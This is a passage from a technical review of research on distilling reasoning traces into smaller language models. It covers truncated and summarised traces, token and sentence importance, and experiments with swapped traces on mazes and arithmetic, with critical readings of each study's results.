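Truncation also harms student models that have to act rather than answer questions. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (Lù and Reddy, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate websites. The teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, completed 2,322 tasks, such as finding an order in a shop's records. Each step became a training example containing the web page, the teacher's reasoning and its next action, such as a click. The reasoning blocks averaged about 1,000 characters.

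They then trained the student on the same steps with the reasoning shortened or removed, and tested it on 381 new tasks from WebArena, a set of realistic websites built for such tests.

| Reasoning in the training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| First 500 characters of each block | 31.0% |
| First 250 characters of each block | 26.8% |
| Undistilled student | 31.0% |

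Lù and Reddy suggest that the student learns to break off mid-thought, which may be worse than learning to act without explicit reasoning. The student trained on 500 characters of reasoning completed only about 10 fewer tasks than the one trained on none, a difference that could easily be chance. The student trained on 250 characters completed 26 fewer, a difference of about two standard errors. That suggests a real effect, but each score seems to come from a single trained model.

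*Compress-Distill* offers a further test, because it includes students trained on answers alone. With full fine-tuning, these students broke down, and two of the three wrote until they hit the limit on nearly every question. The LoRA runs allow a fairer comparison:

| Student | Answer only | Truncated trace |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 39.0 | 47.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.1 | 82.6 |

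Training on truncated traces was worse than training on none for only one of the three students, Llama-3.1-8B. It averaged 1,328 tokens per answer, compared with 180 after training on Ministral's compressed traces of the same length. It had apparently failed to learn where to stop, rather than learning to break off too early.

There is good evidence that student models learn less from unfinished traces than from finished ones of the same length, but whether unfinished traces are worse than no traces depends on the student. Neither study separates the effects of the abrupt ending and the missing conclusion. Cutting traces only at the end of a sentence would help separate them, since it would leave out the conclusion without breaking off mid-sentence.

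Truncation may do little damage when the limit is long. Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, trained three students of 3 to 4 billion parameters on traces for the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. Short to medium traces worked better than long ones, and the students did slightly better with "head truncation", which apparently means keeping the start. But the researchers settled on a limit of 8,192 characters, 16 times the longer limit in the web experiment, so many traces may have remained whole. In *Compress-Distill*, truncation also did the least harm on multiple-choice questions.

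### Summaries and the visible reasoning of commercial models

Chen and colleagues tested summaries on harder mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 full traces from gpt-oss-120B or QwQ-32B, and on summaries of such traces.

| Test | Before | Full, gpt-oss | Summary, gpt-oss | Full, QwQ | Summary, QwQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.2 | 82.3 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 82.7 |
| MATH-500 | 74.0 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 71.8 |
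| AMC 2023 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 21.4 | 53.0 | 23.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.1 | 37.6 | 27.7 | 35.1 | 25.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5 | 25.4 | 12.5 | 14.0 | 11.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 6.5 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| Average | 39.6 | 48.9 | 37.2 | 46.3 | 36.8 |

Summarising the traces removed the whole gain from distillation and left the student 2 to 3 points below its starting score. Chen and colleagues write that summaries reduce the effectiveness of distillation by 2 per cent, but that figure matches only the drop below the undistilled student's score. Compared with full traces, summaries lowered scores by 11.8 points with gpt-oss and 9.5 with QwQ.

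The undistilled student's AMC score of 22.7 looks suspiciously low, because every other undistilled student in the paper did better on AMC than on OlympiadBench, which is harder. If the score is a mistake, the gain from full traces was smaller than it appears, but the gap between full traces and summaries is unaffected.

On GSM8K's school word problems, students trained on summaries did as well as those trained on full traces when the traces came from gpt-oss, and scored 3 points lower when they came from QwQ. On AMC, the gap was 30 points or more. This may explain why compression did so much less damage in *Compress-Distill*, where GSM8K supplied three-quarters of the mathematics questions. A summary preserves the direct route that is often enough to solve an easy problem, but it leaves out the examples of trying several approaches that a student may need for a hard one.

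Chen and colleagues also trained students on the visible reasoning of two commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct averaged 52.8 before training, 28.2 after training on Gemini's text and 41.6 after training on Claude's. It reached 73 to 74 after training on full traces from gpt-oss or QwQ. Training on Gemini's text lowered its GSM8K score from 93.7 to 63.7. The base version of the student, which had no instruction training, averaged 25.0 before training, 18.2 after training on Gemini's text and 25.3 after training on Claude's.

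They attribute these results to compression, since the commercial text was much shorter than QwQ's. But the teacher also changed, so something else about how the commercial models write may have hurt the students. Full traces can also lower scores. Training on DeepSeek-R1's full traces lowered Llama-3.1-70B-Base's score from 21.6 to 18.4.

Copying errors in the paper make some of its other results unusable. The Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rows for Gemini and Claude match the rows for summaries of gpt-oss and QwQ traces in every score. At least one pair must be wrong, and there is no way to tell which, so neither pair is usable. Two Qwen base students of very different sizes also have the same results on five of six tests after training on DeepSeek-R1's traces. The text lists DeepSeek-R1 as a source of the summaries, but the table lists gpt-oss. The summary experiment needs to be repeated before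 anyone relies on its exact figures.

Lù and Reddy came closer to holding the teacher constant. They trained a student model for web tasks on work that Gemini 3 Pro produced with a high thinking budget, which lets the model reason for longer before it acts. The student completed 24.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 41.5 per cent when the same teacher had a reduced budget. The visible reasoning was no longer than with the reduced budget, so they suspect that more of the thinking stayed hidden and the visible part was closer to a summary, but they could not see the hidden part to check. The teacher also completed fewer tasks with the high budget, although the students normally trained only on its successes.

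### What a shortened trace has to keep

Cutting text that duplicates something else in the trace does the least harm, and cutting the steps that lead to the answer does the most. Length is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a cut does. In mathematics, Ministral's compressed traces had the same number of tokens as the truncated ones but still led from the question to the answer.

For hard problems, the student seems to need examples of failed attempts and what the teacher did next, as well as a complete route to the answer. DLCoT's first stage of pruning kept these examples, and its second stage removed them. One example of each kind of failure may be enough, since removing the repeats did no clear harm.

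If shortening is safe because traces contain duplicated text, it should do more harm to a concise teacher's traces. The results in *Compress-Distill* fit this prediction. The compressors removed a smaller share of gpt-oss-120B's traces than of the Qwen teacher's, yet accuracy fell further with gpt-oss-120B's traces in 13 of 14 comparisons and equally in the other. Output limits may explain part of this difference, because they lowered some of the scores for the Qwen teacher's full traces. But randomly deleting steps also did more damage to gpt-oss-120B's traces than to DeepSeek-R1's, as described earlier.

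A limit on the student's output length can reverse the result. Llama-3.1-8B did better at mathematics when trained on compressed traces because it could finish its answers within 8,192 tokens. With a higher limit, full traces might have worked better. A developer choosing between them should therefore test the student with the output limit it will have in deployment.

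## Which steps and words carry the useful signal

A trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the student may need only some of them. Researchers have looked for the useful parts at every scale, from whole sections to single words. They call a part important for one of three reasons:

- Students do worse when it is missing from their training data.
- A model reaches a different answer when the part changes while the model is writing.
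- The part causes a large update to the student's parameters during training.

These can disagree. The earlier trace looks for the smallest multiple of 3 that is one less than a multiple of 5. The "Wait" in step 3 causes a large update because it is hard to predict (the teacher could as easily have written "But" or "Hmm"), yet swapping it for "But" leaves the answer at 9. The 10 in "4, 7, 10" is easy to predict and causes almost no update, but a model that writes 11 there may miss the answer. If a worked solution after the trace repeats "n = 9", deleting that line from the training trace may not hurt the student, even though changing it to "n = 6" during generation could make the answer wrong.

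### Masking the question, the trace or the answer

In *Distilling the Essence*, Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues (2025) measured what the question, the trace, and the answer section that follows it each contribute to a training example. They used loss masking, in which the student reads the whole example but the loss counts only the tokens in chosen sections.

The teachers were Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and the students were Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The traces came from public collections of text generated by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview, not from the teachers. Half of the loss was the usual one, and the other half pushed the student's probabilities for every possible next token towards the teacher's.

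Students did worst when the loss covered only the answer section, and only slightly better when it also covered the question. They did much better whenever the loss covered the trace, and adding other sections to the trace made little difference.

Part of the reason is that the trace supplied 77 per cent of the tokens in both collections used for this test. The sections also repeat each other. According to a GPT-5.1 comparison of 100 examples from one collection, OpenThoughts, the trace contained everything of substance from the question in 99 cases and from the answer section in 89. The answer section is therefore redundant when it follows a sound trace, but it may still be useful when the trace is damaged, as it was in the experiments where Li, Cao and colleagues left the answer section intact.

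Masking a trace, unlike deleting it, leaves the trace in the student's context during training. A student whose loss covers only the answer section is trained to answer from a finished trace, but at test time it has to write the trace itself, which it was never trained to do.

### Training on the first half

Chen, Kothapalli and colleagues then shortened the training examples to the first 10 per cent of each, the first 20 per cent, and so on. They tested the students on AIME 2024 and 2025, with 64 attempts at each problem. Students trained on only the first half of each example reached 91 per cent of the accuracy of those trained on full examples.

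This table averages results over both tests and three teacher-student pairs, whose students have 4 or 8 billion parameters. The last column shows how far into the example, on average, the correct answer first appears.

| Collection | Full examples | First half | Answer first appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts | 26.3 | 25.6 | 43% |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 22.3 | 20.1 | 42% |
| Synthetic-1 | 25.8 | 23.2 | 41% |
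| Nemotron | 27.0 | 25.2 | 56% |
| SkyT1 | 23.2 | 19.4 | 54% |

For the two collections tested at every length, accuracy rose as the examples got longer and then levelled off. It began to level off between 20 and 60 per cent of the full length, depending on the student models and the test. That is the shortest portion that could be considered enough, although accuracy still rose a little beyond it. The students with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters stayed close to their starting scores at every length.

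The 91 per cent is a share of the final score, so the students kept less than 91 per cent of their gain from distillation.

The researchers' explanation is that a trace usually reaches the correct answer near the middle, and the rest is checks and restatements. The table supports this only weakly. The answer appears much later in Nemotron's traces than in Synthetic-1's, but halving Nemotron's traces hurt students less.

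Training on the second half instead gave much lower accuracy. That comparison puts the later tokens at a disadvantage, because the second half starts mid-argument and omits the question. A better test would keep the first half visible but mask it from the loss.

Truncation harmed mathematical performance far more in *Compress-Distill* than in *Distilling the Essence*. *Compress-Distill* made deeper cuts and kept the answer after them. *Distilling the Essence* also removes the answer and any end-of-text marker, so the student gets no examples of stopping early.

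### Finding key steps by comparing right and wrong traces

Length is a crude way to choose which parts of a trace to keep. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Capture the Key in Reasoning to Enhance CoT Distillation Generalization*, estimate that only about 4.7 per cent of a trace decides its conclusion. They call these parts key reasoning steps, but the figure is the average share of text, not of steps, that differs between a right and a wrong version of the same trace.

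Their teacher was ChatGPT and their main student was LLaMA2-7B. The method has four stages:

1. The teacher answers the training questions, and the researchers keep both its right and its wrong traces.
2. The teacher writes a counterpart to each. For a wrong trace, it sees the correct answer and writes a corrected version. For a right trace, it sees examples of right and wrong pairs and writes a version that goes wrong.
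3. The student trains in the usual way on all the correct traces, including the corrected ones.
4. A program finds the smallest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one member of each pair into the other. The student then trains only on the tokens that differ. The loss raises their probability in the right version and, with one-fortieth of the weight, lowers it in the wrong version.

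Suppose the wrong counterpart of the earlier trace reads "Add one to each to get 4, 7, 10. The 7 works. So n = 6." It differs from the original in two places, where 7 replaces 10 and 6 replaces 9. All the extra training would go to those numbers rather than to the list of multiples.

Averaged over five sets of reasoning questions, the student scored 41.8 after standard distillation, 44.3 when the corrected traces were added, and 46.5 after the extra training on key tokens. This extra training therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 4.7 points gained. Training only on key tokens from the right versions gave 45.0, and training only on those from the wrong versions gave 44.3, the same as without this extra training.

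Besides reasoning steps, the comparison picks out the final answer and, in the pair that Dai and colleagues print, different wordings of the same facts. An equal amount of extra training on randomly chosen tokens would show how much of the 2.2 points depends on which tokens are selected.

### Sentences that change the answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) directly tested how much each sentence affects a trace's outcome. They used a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, chose ten MATH problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each.

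For every sentence, they had the model finish the trace 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. From the second group they used only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. The importance of the sentence is then

Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)), summed over all final answers a,

where q(a) is how often the model reaches answer a with the original sentence and p(a) is how often it does so with a different one. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If there are two possible answers, and the model reaches the correct one 90 per cent of the time with the sentence and 50 per cent without it, the importance is 0.51.

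Sentences that set out a plan or express doubt scored highest on average, while sentences that recalled a fact or did a calculation scored lower. Bogdan and colleagues call the most influential sentences thought anchors.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model starts by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. That is wrong, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. If the model then decides to convert the number to decimal, it will get 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹ and so has 19 binary digits. That decision determines the answer, and each line of arithmetic after it matters less by this measure, because the model would probably do the same arithmetic if it started that line again.

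A different test reverses the ranking. When the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately, calculations changed its answer the most. A plan to convert to decimal helps little if the model must answer before converting anything. Even with the same model and traces, which sentences matter most depends on whether the model is allowed to keep writing.

Some of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier text to later text, focused on a few earlier sentences. These heads also gave more attention to plans, doubts and checks. But the correlation between the attention a sentence received and its effect on later sentences was only 0.22.

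### Damaging the anchors

Thought anchors affect a model as it writes, but this does not prove that a student needs them in its training data. Hartman, Javaraman and colleagues (2026) tested removing them as a defence against distillation in *Hiding in Plain Sight*. Their method, TraceGuard, deletes likely anchors and leaves the final answer alone. Identifying anchors properly takes a lot of computation, so TraceGuard relies on the words that typically open such sentences.

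The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1. The columns show accuracy after distillation, by the maximum number of sentences removed from each trace.

| Student and test | None | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 20.9 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 15.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B, MATH | 20.1 | 18.2 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 49.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 37.0 | 36.2 | 33.2 | 31.7 |

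Accuracy fell further each time more sentences were removed. Removing random sentences did substantially less harm to the one student tested that way, so the loss does not come only from having less text. These are the best results so far connecting the sentences that steer a model's answer with those a student needs in training.

The damage is less selective than the idea suggests, though. At the highest setting, TraceGuard removed about 35 per cent of the tokens from the MATH traces. Opening words are also an unreliable guide to anchors, and the method fails on traces that do not use them. The study gives no scores for the students before distillation. Its students are small and weak, and the researchers excluded two further pairings of student and test because the scores were so close to guessing.

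### Words that cause large updates

The size of an update at a single token follows from the loss. The student gives every token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), summed over all tokens j.

If the teacher wrote token c, the loss at that position is −log p꜀. Differentiating it with respect to each score gives p꜀ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token. Training therefore raises the score of the correct token and lowers all the others in proportion to their probabilities. Ding and colleagues measure the size of this correction by adding up the squares:

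(p꜀ − 1)² + Σ pᵢ² over the other tokens = Σ pᵢ² + 1 − 2p꜀, where the last sum covers every token.

Suppose there are only two candidates. If the correct one has probability 0.9, the squared gradient is 0.81 + 0.01 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.02. If it has probability 0.1, the squared gradient is 0.01 + 0.81 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.62, which is 81 times as large.

The size of the correction also depends on how the student's probability is spread over the wrong tokens. If the correct token has probability 0.1 and the remaining 0.9 is spread evenly over 900 tokens, the squared gradient is about 0.81. The correction is largest when the student is confident in one wrong token.

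Ding and colleagues applied this reasoning to the words in a trace. They found many instances of "hmm", "wait" and similar self-talk among the tokens to which a student gave low probability. "Hmm" and "wait" also stayed less probable than the average token at successive stages of training. The researchers inferred that these words disproportionately influence what the student learns, so their rewriting method, PART, removes them.

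Li, Xi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the loss. A small share of tokens with high loss supplies most of the training signal, and routine tokens such as those in "3 + 2 = 5" supply little. After training on DeepSeek-R1's traces, tokens that typically mark a turn in the reasoning still had an average loss of 1.53, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.22.

But a large update may teach the student nothing. If the teacher opens half of its retractions with "Wait" and half with "Hmm", at random, the best a student can do is give each a probability of 0.5. The squared gradient is then 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 − 1 = 0.5 every time, however long training continues. Each "Wait" pushes the student towards "Wait" and each "Hmm" pushes it back by the same amount, so the updates stay large but cancel out. If a word remains improbable throughout training, the student may be unable to predict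 when the teacher will choose it.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point more generally: loss alone can't distinguish a hard reasoning step from a noisy token. Some training methods give surprising tokens less weight. One method in the survey weights each token in proportion to exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the token's loss and τ is the median loss in the batch. If τ were 1, a token with probability 0.1 would get one-ninth the weight of a token with probability 0.9. In the example with two candidates, this would exactly cancel the difference in length between the two tokens' gradients.

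### Replacing the words and keeping the moves

Chen, Du and colleagues tested whether students need these keywords by making two altered copies of a set of QwQ traces. They replaced each keyword with one of four alternatives in the first copy, and removed the keywords but kept the reasoning moves they had introduced in the second. They trained identical models on the original and altered traces, using between 1,000 and 20,000 examples.

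Students learned faster with the original keywords, but those that had never seen them reached comparable accuracy with enough training. This finding is better supported for replacing keywords than for removing them, because the results chart labels both altered sets as replacements.

Li, Cao and colleagues removed keywords at only one training size. If keywords mainly affect how fast the student learns, the loss they measured should depend on how long the student trains.

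Keywords could speed up learning because they make the next move easier to predict. After "Alternatively", a student model can predict a new approach without having to infer the change from the content. Chen, Du and colleagues also found that fine-tuning gave a model internal features that respond to connectives such as "Maybe", "But" and "Alternatively". They interpret these features as representing the moves rather than the words. The replacement experiment fits that interpretation, but the features alone could support either one.

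TraceGuard's results are compatible with this. It uses words such as "Wait" to find sentences, but removes the whole sentence, including the objection or new plan. Student models performed worse without these sentences, but eventually did not need the words that open them.

### Training only on the tokens that decide the answer

Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, came closest to comparing different kinds of importance in one experiment. They had five models solve school word problems from GSM8K and kept the correct solutions. At each token, they substituted the model's second choice and then its third, and let the model finish the solution each time. They called the original token critical if both attempts ended in a wrong answer.

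Fewer than 12 per cent of tokens were critical. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on all the tokens in its solutions, on only the critical tokens, or on an equal number of the tokens it was most uncertain about. Large updates usually come from uncertain tokens. The scores are averages over eleven mathematics tests.

| Model | Before | All tokens | Uncertain tokens | Critical tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
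| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 61.1 | 60.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 38.7 | 37.8 | 39.2 |
| OLMo2-7B | 33.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 42.3 |

Training on critical tokens gave the best average for every model, though Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.5 points over training on all tokens. Training on uncertain tokens beat training on all tokens for two models and did slightly worse for the other three. So whether a token decides the answer was a better guide to its value in training than how uncertain the model was about it.

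Wadhwa and colleagues' result with short rationales supports the same conclusion, since their student models learned as much from the 15 tokens that most influenced the answer as from the full text.

However, Ruan and colleagues' models learned from their own solutions, in which every token was already the model's first choice. In distillation, the teacher often writes something the student would not have written. A student may need many non-critical tokens to learn how to produce a long trace, which a model training on its own short solutions already knows how to do.

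### Traces in a familiar style

The gradient at a token depends on the probability the student gave it. Students can give the same phrase different probabilities, so the same trace produces different updates in each. A student might learn more from the same answer if the trace leading to it were in a more familiar style.

In *TraceForge*, Wang (2026) trained two student models from the 9-billion-parameter base model Qwen3.5-9B. The training set had 5,000 examples of a coding agent at work, with answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. One student trained on the reasoning that accompanied those answers, while the other trained on the same questions and answers with new reasoning in the style of the Qwen family.

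A separate Qwen model learned from 10,000 conversations with Qwen3.8-Max to write the new reasoning from the question and the answer. Wang then trained it against a second model whose task was to distinguish its traces from real ones.

The student trained on Qwen-style traces finished 3.7 points higher on HumanEval+ (68.3 against 64.6) and 7.1 points higher on MBPP+ (59.5 against 52.4), two sets of short programming tasks. The HumanEval+ gap is 6 of 164 tasks and could easily be chance. The MBPP+ gap is 27 of 378 tasks, about two standard errors, and the Qwen-style student led on MBPP+ all five times Wang tested it during training.

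Each result comes from one training run, and the runs were unstable. The student trained on Fable 5's reasoning scored 66.5 on HumanEval+ after 600 steps, 33.5 after 1,200 and 64.6 at the end. Stopping at 600 steps would have put it ten points ahead of the other student on that test.

It is also unclear whether the Fable 5 text Wang used was the full reasoning or a summary. Wang describes it as real reasoning traces but also says that no provider releases the real trace. If it was a summary, the Qwen-style traces may have done better because they were complete, as summaries have done badly as training material in other experiments. Wang acknowledges that the comparison does not isolate style from other differences.

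A familiar style alone was not enough to produce high scores. A student trained on Qwen3.8-Max's own traces and answers scored only 47.0 and 24.6 on the two tests, although the different answers may partly explain the low scores.

The Qwen-style traces also came from a writer that could see the answer, a feature that harmed the model in Lee and colleagues' experiment. They may have avoided causing the same harm because the writer had learned from real traces that work towards an answer instead of announcing it early.

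### Traces built for one student

*Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adapts traces to a single student instead of a family of models. In its method, REDIST, another model edits the student's own attempts at questions that require combining facts from several documents. If the student's answer was right, the editor removes unsupported claims and makes the connections between facts explicit. If it was wrong, the editor also receives the correct answer and repairs the reasoning.

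REDIST then gives a frozen copy of the student the documents, the question and each version of the trace. It discards any version that doesn't lead the copy to the correct answer, and keeps the remaining version that makes that answer most probable.

The main student was Qwen3-8B, trained on questions from MuSiQue. The other three columns are tests whose questions it did not train on.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | QuALITY |
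|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 51.6 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| Answers only | 56.2 | 47.9 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Student's own correct traces | 42.6 | 52.1 | 51.2 | 62.7 |
| REDIST | 58.4 | 68.6 | 63.3 | 64.0 |

Training on REDIST traces beat training on answers alone by 20.7 points on 2Wiki but by only 2.2 points on MuSiQue, about one standard error with 1,000 test questions. Training on answers alone taught the student to do well on MuSiQue but made it worse on the other three tests. The measured benefit of a trace therefore depends on the test as well as the student, and it can be much smaller on a test that resembles the training questions.

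The student's own unedited traces were as familiar to it as possible, but they were much less useful than the edited ones. Editing may not explain the whole difference, because REDIST also chose among several versions and weighted the answer more heavily in the loss. Three other methods that selected traces to suit the student scored between 60.0 and 63.0 on 2Wiki, so selection may produce a large part of the gain without any rewriting.

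## Whether a trace must relate to its problem

Picking out the most useful parts of a trace only makes sense if it matters that the trace is about the question it comes with. Some experiments cast doubt on this. Researchers gave each training problem a trace from a different problem, kept the correct answer, and found that students learned as much as they did from the right traces. The argument that some of them draw from this has two premises and a conclusion:

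1. If students learn from what a trace means, they should learn much less from a trace about another problem.
2. In some experiments, they learn just as much.
3. In those experiments, therefore, the benefit does not come from what the trace means.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both are open to question. Swapping traces removes their relation to the problem but not all of their meaning. For the earlier problem of finding the smallest multiple of 3 that is one less than a multiple of 5, an unrelated trace might contain a search for a multiple of 4 that is one less than a multiple of 7, with a rejected first guess and the answer 20. This is useless for finding 9, but it makes sense in itself, and a student could still learn from it how to list candidates and test them.

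The second premise depends on the baseline. If a student can learn everything it needs from the answers alone, unrelated traces will look as good as correct ones while contributing nothing.

### Searching the wrong maze

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), which trained small models with the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture to solve mazes. The models started from random parameters, so they knew no language and had never seen a puzzle. Each maze was a 30 by 30 grid with walls, a start and a goal. The answer was a path, which counted as correct if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal.

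The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells that it has found but not yet explored. It repeatedly removes the cell with the lowest sum of distance from the start and estimated distance to the goal, and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. When it removes the goal, it traces the path back to the start.

Suppose the start is at (1, 3), the goal is at (2, 5), and the cell at (1, 4) is free. The trace will then contain this line:

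create 1 4 c1 c2

This line records that A* added the cell at (1, 4) to its list, one step from the start and an estimated two steps from the goal. A line beginning with "close" records that A* removed a cell from the list. Because the format is strict, a program can replay a trace and find its first illegal operation, which is not possible with ordinary prose.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained one student on answers alone, one on correct traces and one on swapped traces, which gave each maze the search from an unrelated maze followed by the correct path for the original maze. Each student was trained on 500,000 problems. The training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which leaves exactly one route between any two cells. Of the four unfamiliar maze types, two (Kruskal and depth-first) also have no loops, while the other two are more like caves, with open spaces and several possible routes.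 The researchers also trained a second pair of students on one of these cave types, which they call Searchformer-style after an earlier maze-solving model.

The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes of each type that the students solved.

| Training mazes | Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Answers alone | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
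| Wilson | Correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | Swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Searchformer-style | Swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Among students trained on Wilson mazes, those given swapped traces did about as well on mazes without loops as those given correct traces, and both did far better than those given answers alone. Among students trained on Searchformer-style mazes, those given swapped traces did better than those given correct traces on every maze type, and led by 33 points on the two cave types. That lead was about 22 points in a second pair of runs that started from different random parameters, so it is not an accident of one run. No student was trained on answers alone for these mazes, so it is unknown how much either kind of trace helped.

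The students trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace. Their searches usually began from a cell that was not the start, or ran into a wall, and were presumably searches of another maze. The students then wrote a correct path through the maze they were given.

Even students trained on correct traces sometimes solved a maze after an invalid search. The test for validity was strict, since a single illegal operation made a whole trace invalid. For the student trained on Wilson mazes, only 2.3 per cent of correct answers on familiar problems followed an invalid trace. For the student trained on Searchformer-style mazes, the share was between 7 and 19 per cent, depending on the maze type. In another experiment, a student trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens was tested on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500. It solved only 16.2 per cent of them, and almost half of those correct answers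 followed an invalid trace. A correct answer was therefore good evidence of a valid trace on familiar mazes but poor evidence on harder ones.

One possible reason the swapped traces succeeded is that students trained on correct traces come to depend on their own searches. When a maze is unfamiliar, the search goes wrong and so does the answer. A student that has learned to ignore its trace can write a familiar kind of search and then find the path without using it. Across all five test sets, 36 per cent of the outputs from the Wilson student trained on correct traces contained a line that the checking program could not read, compared with 10 per cent for the student trained on swapped traces. Students trained on correct traces also often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit.

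This explanation also fits a test with 50,000 Wilson mazes in which Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces. Accuracy on Wilson mazes was 60 to 65 per cent, lower than when they swapped none or all of the traces, where accuracy was high. A student trained on both kinds of trace has no basis for either using or ignoring its own.

Reinforcement learning did not restore the connection between trace and maze. The Wilson student trained on swapped traces improved from 83.3 to 99.5 per cent, but its traces remained entirely invalid. The student trained on correct traces improved from 79.9 to 89.6 per cent. The reward depended on the path, so it did not encourage the student to search the right maze.

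### The same swap with a pretrained student

A model that starts from random parameters and sees only mazes is very different from the students in the rest of this research, which could already read, write and do some mathematics before distillation. Starting from scratch gives researchers more control, because they don't have to guess what the model had already learned. But the result may not apply to ordinary distillation.

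Valmeekam and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base. They wrote the A* traces as sentences, such as "Adding Node with coordinates (16,15) in the open list", and fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

| Training text | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Searchformer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Answers alone | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
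| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, since training on swapped traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 1.3 to 98.0 per cent. But training on answers alone raised it to 99.7 per cent. Swapped traces did no better than answers alone on four of the five maze types, and were 23 points worse on Drunkard's walk mazes. On the fifth type, both students solved less than 1 per cent. Correct traces beat answers alone by 21 points on depth-first mazes, so this student learned something from them, but it apparently learned nothing useful from traces about the wrong maze.

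Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen maze problems before and needed only to learn the answer format. If so, the answers-only score leaves little room for any trace to help on the easier types. That weakens the test, but the result is still not evidence that unrelated traces help.

It is less clear why swapped traces helped so much when the student was trained from scratch. They may have taught it about grids in general, since a typical A* trace contains hundreds of lines about neighbouring cells and distances, and coordinate arithmetic is the same in every maze. A pretrained model may already know enough about coordinates to do without swapped traces. Another possibility is that writing a trace gives the student more computation before it answers, whatever the trace contains.

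### Swapped traces for longer calculations

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tried the swap on school mathematics in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Their problems come from iGSM, a program that generates word problems about linked quantities. In one example, the solver is given the number of each organ in a manatee and the number of manatees in each salt marsh, and must find the number of organs in the marsh. The trace defines one quantity per sentence and calculates it from earlier ones. All answers are remainders after division by 23, which keeps the numbers small.

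The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations. Besides the swapped traces, they tried traces with all the tokens in the first part shuffled and the rest intact. The table gives accuracy by the number of operations a problem needs.

| Training text | 5 operations | 10 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
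| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 100.0 | 95.4 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| Whole trace shuffled | 84.6 | 12.9 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| Swapped traces | 96.5 | 36.6 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Answers alone | 98.2 | 58.2 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 per cent, so the last two students solved almost no problems with 20 operations. Over all problems with up to 15 operations, most of which were short, the student trained on swapped traces scored 81.7 per cent, while the student trained on answers alone scored 87.6. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made no difference.

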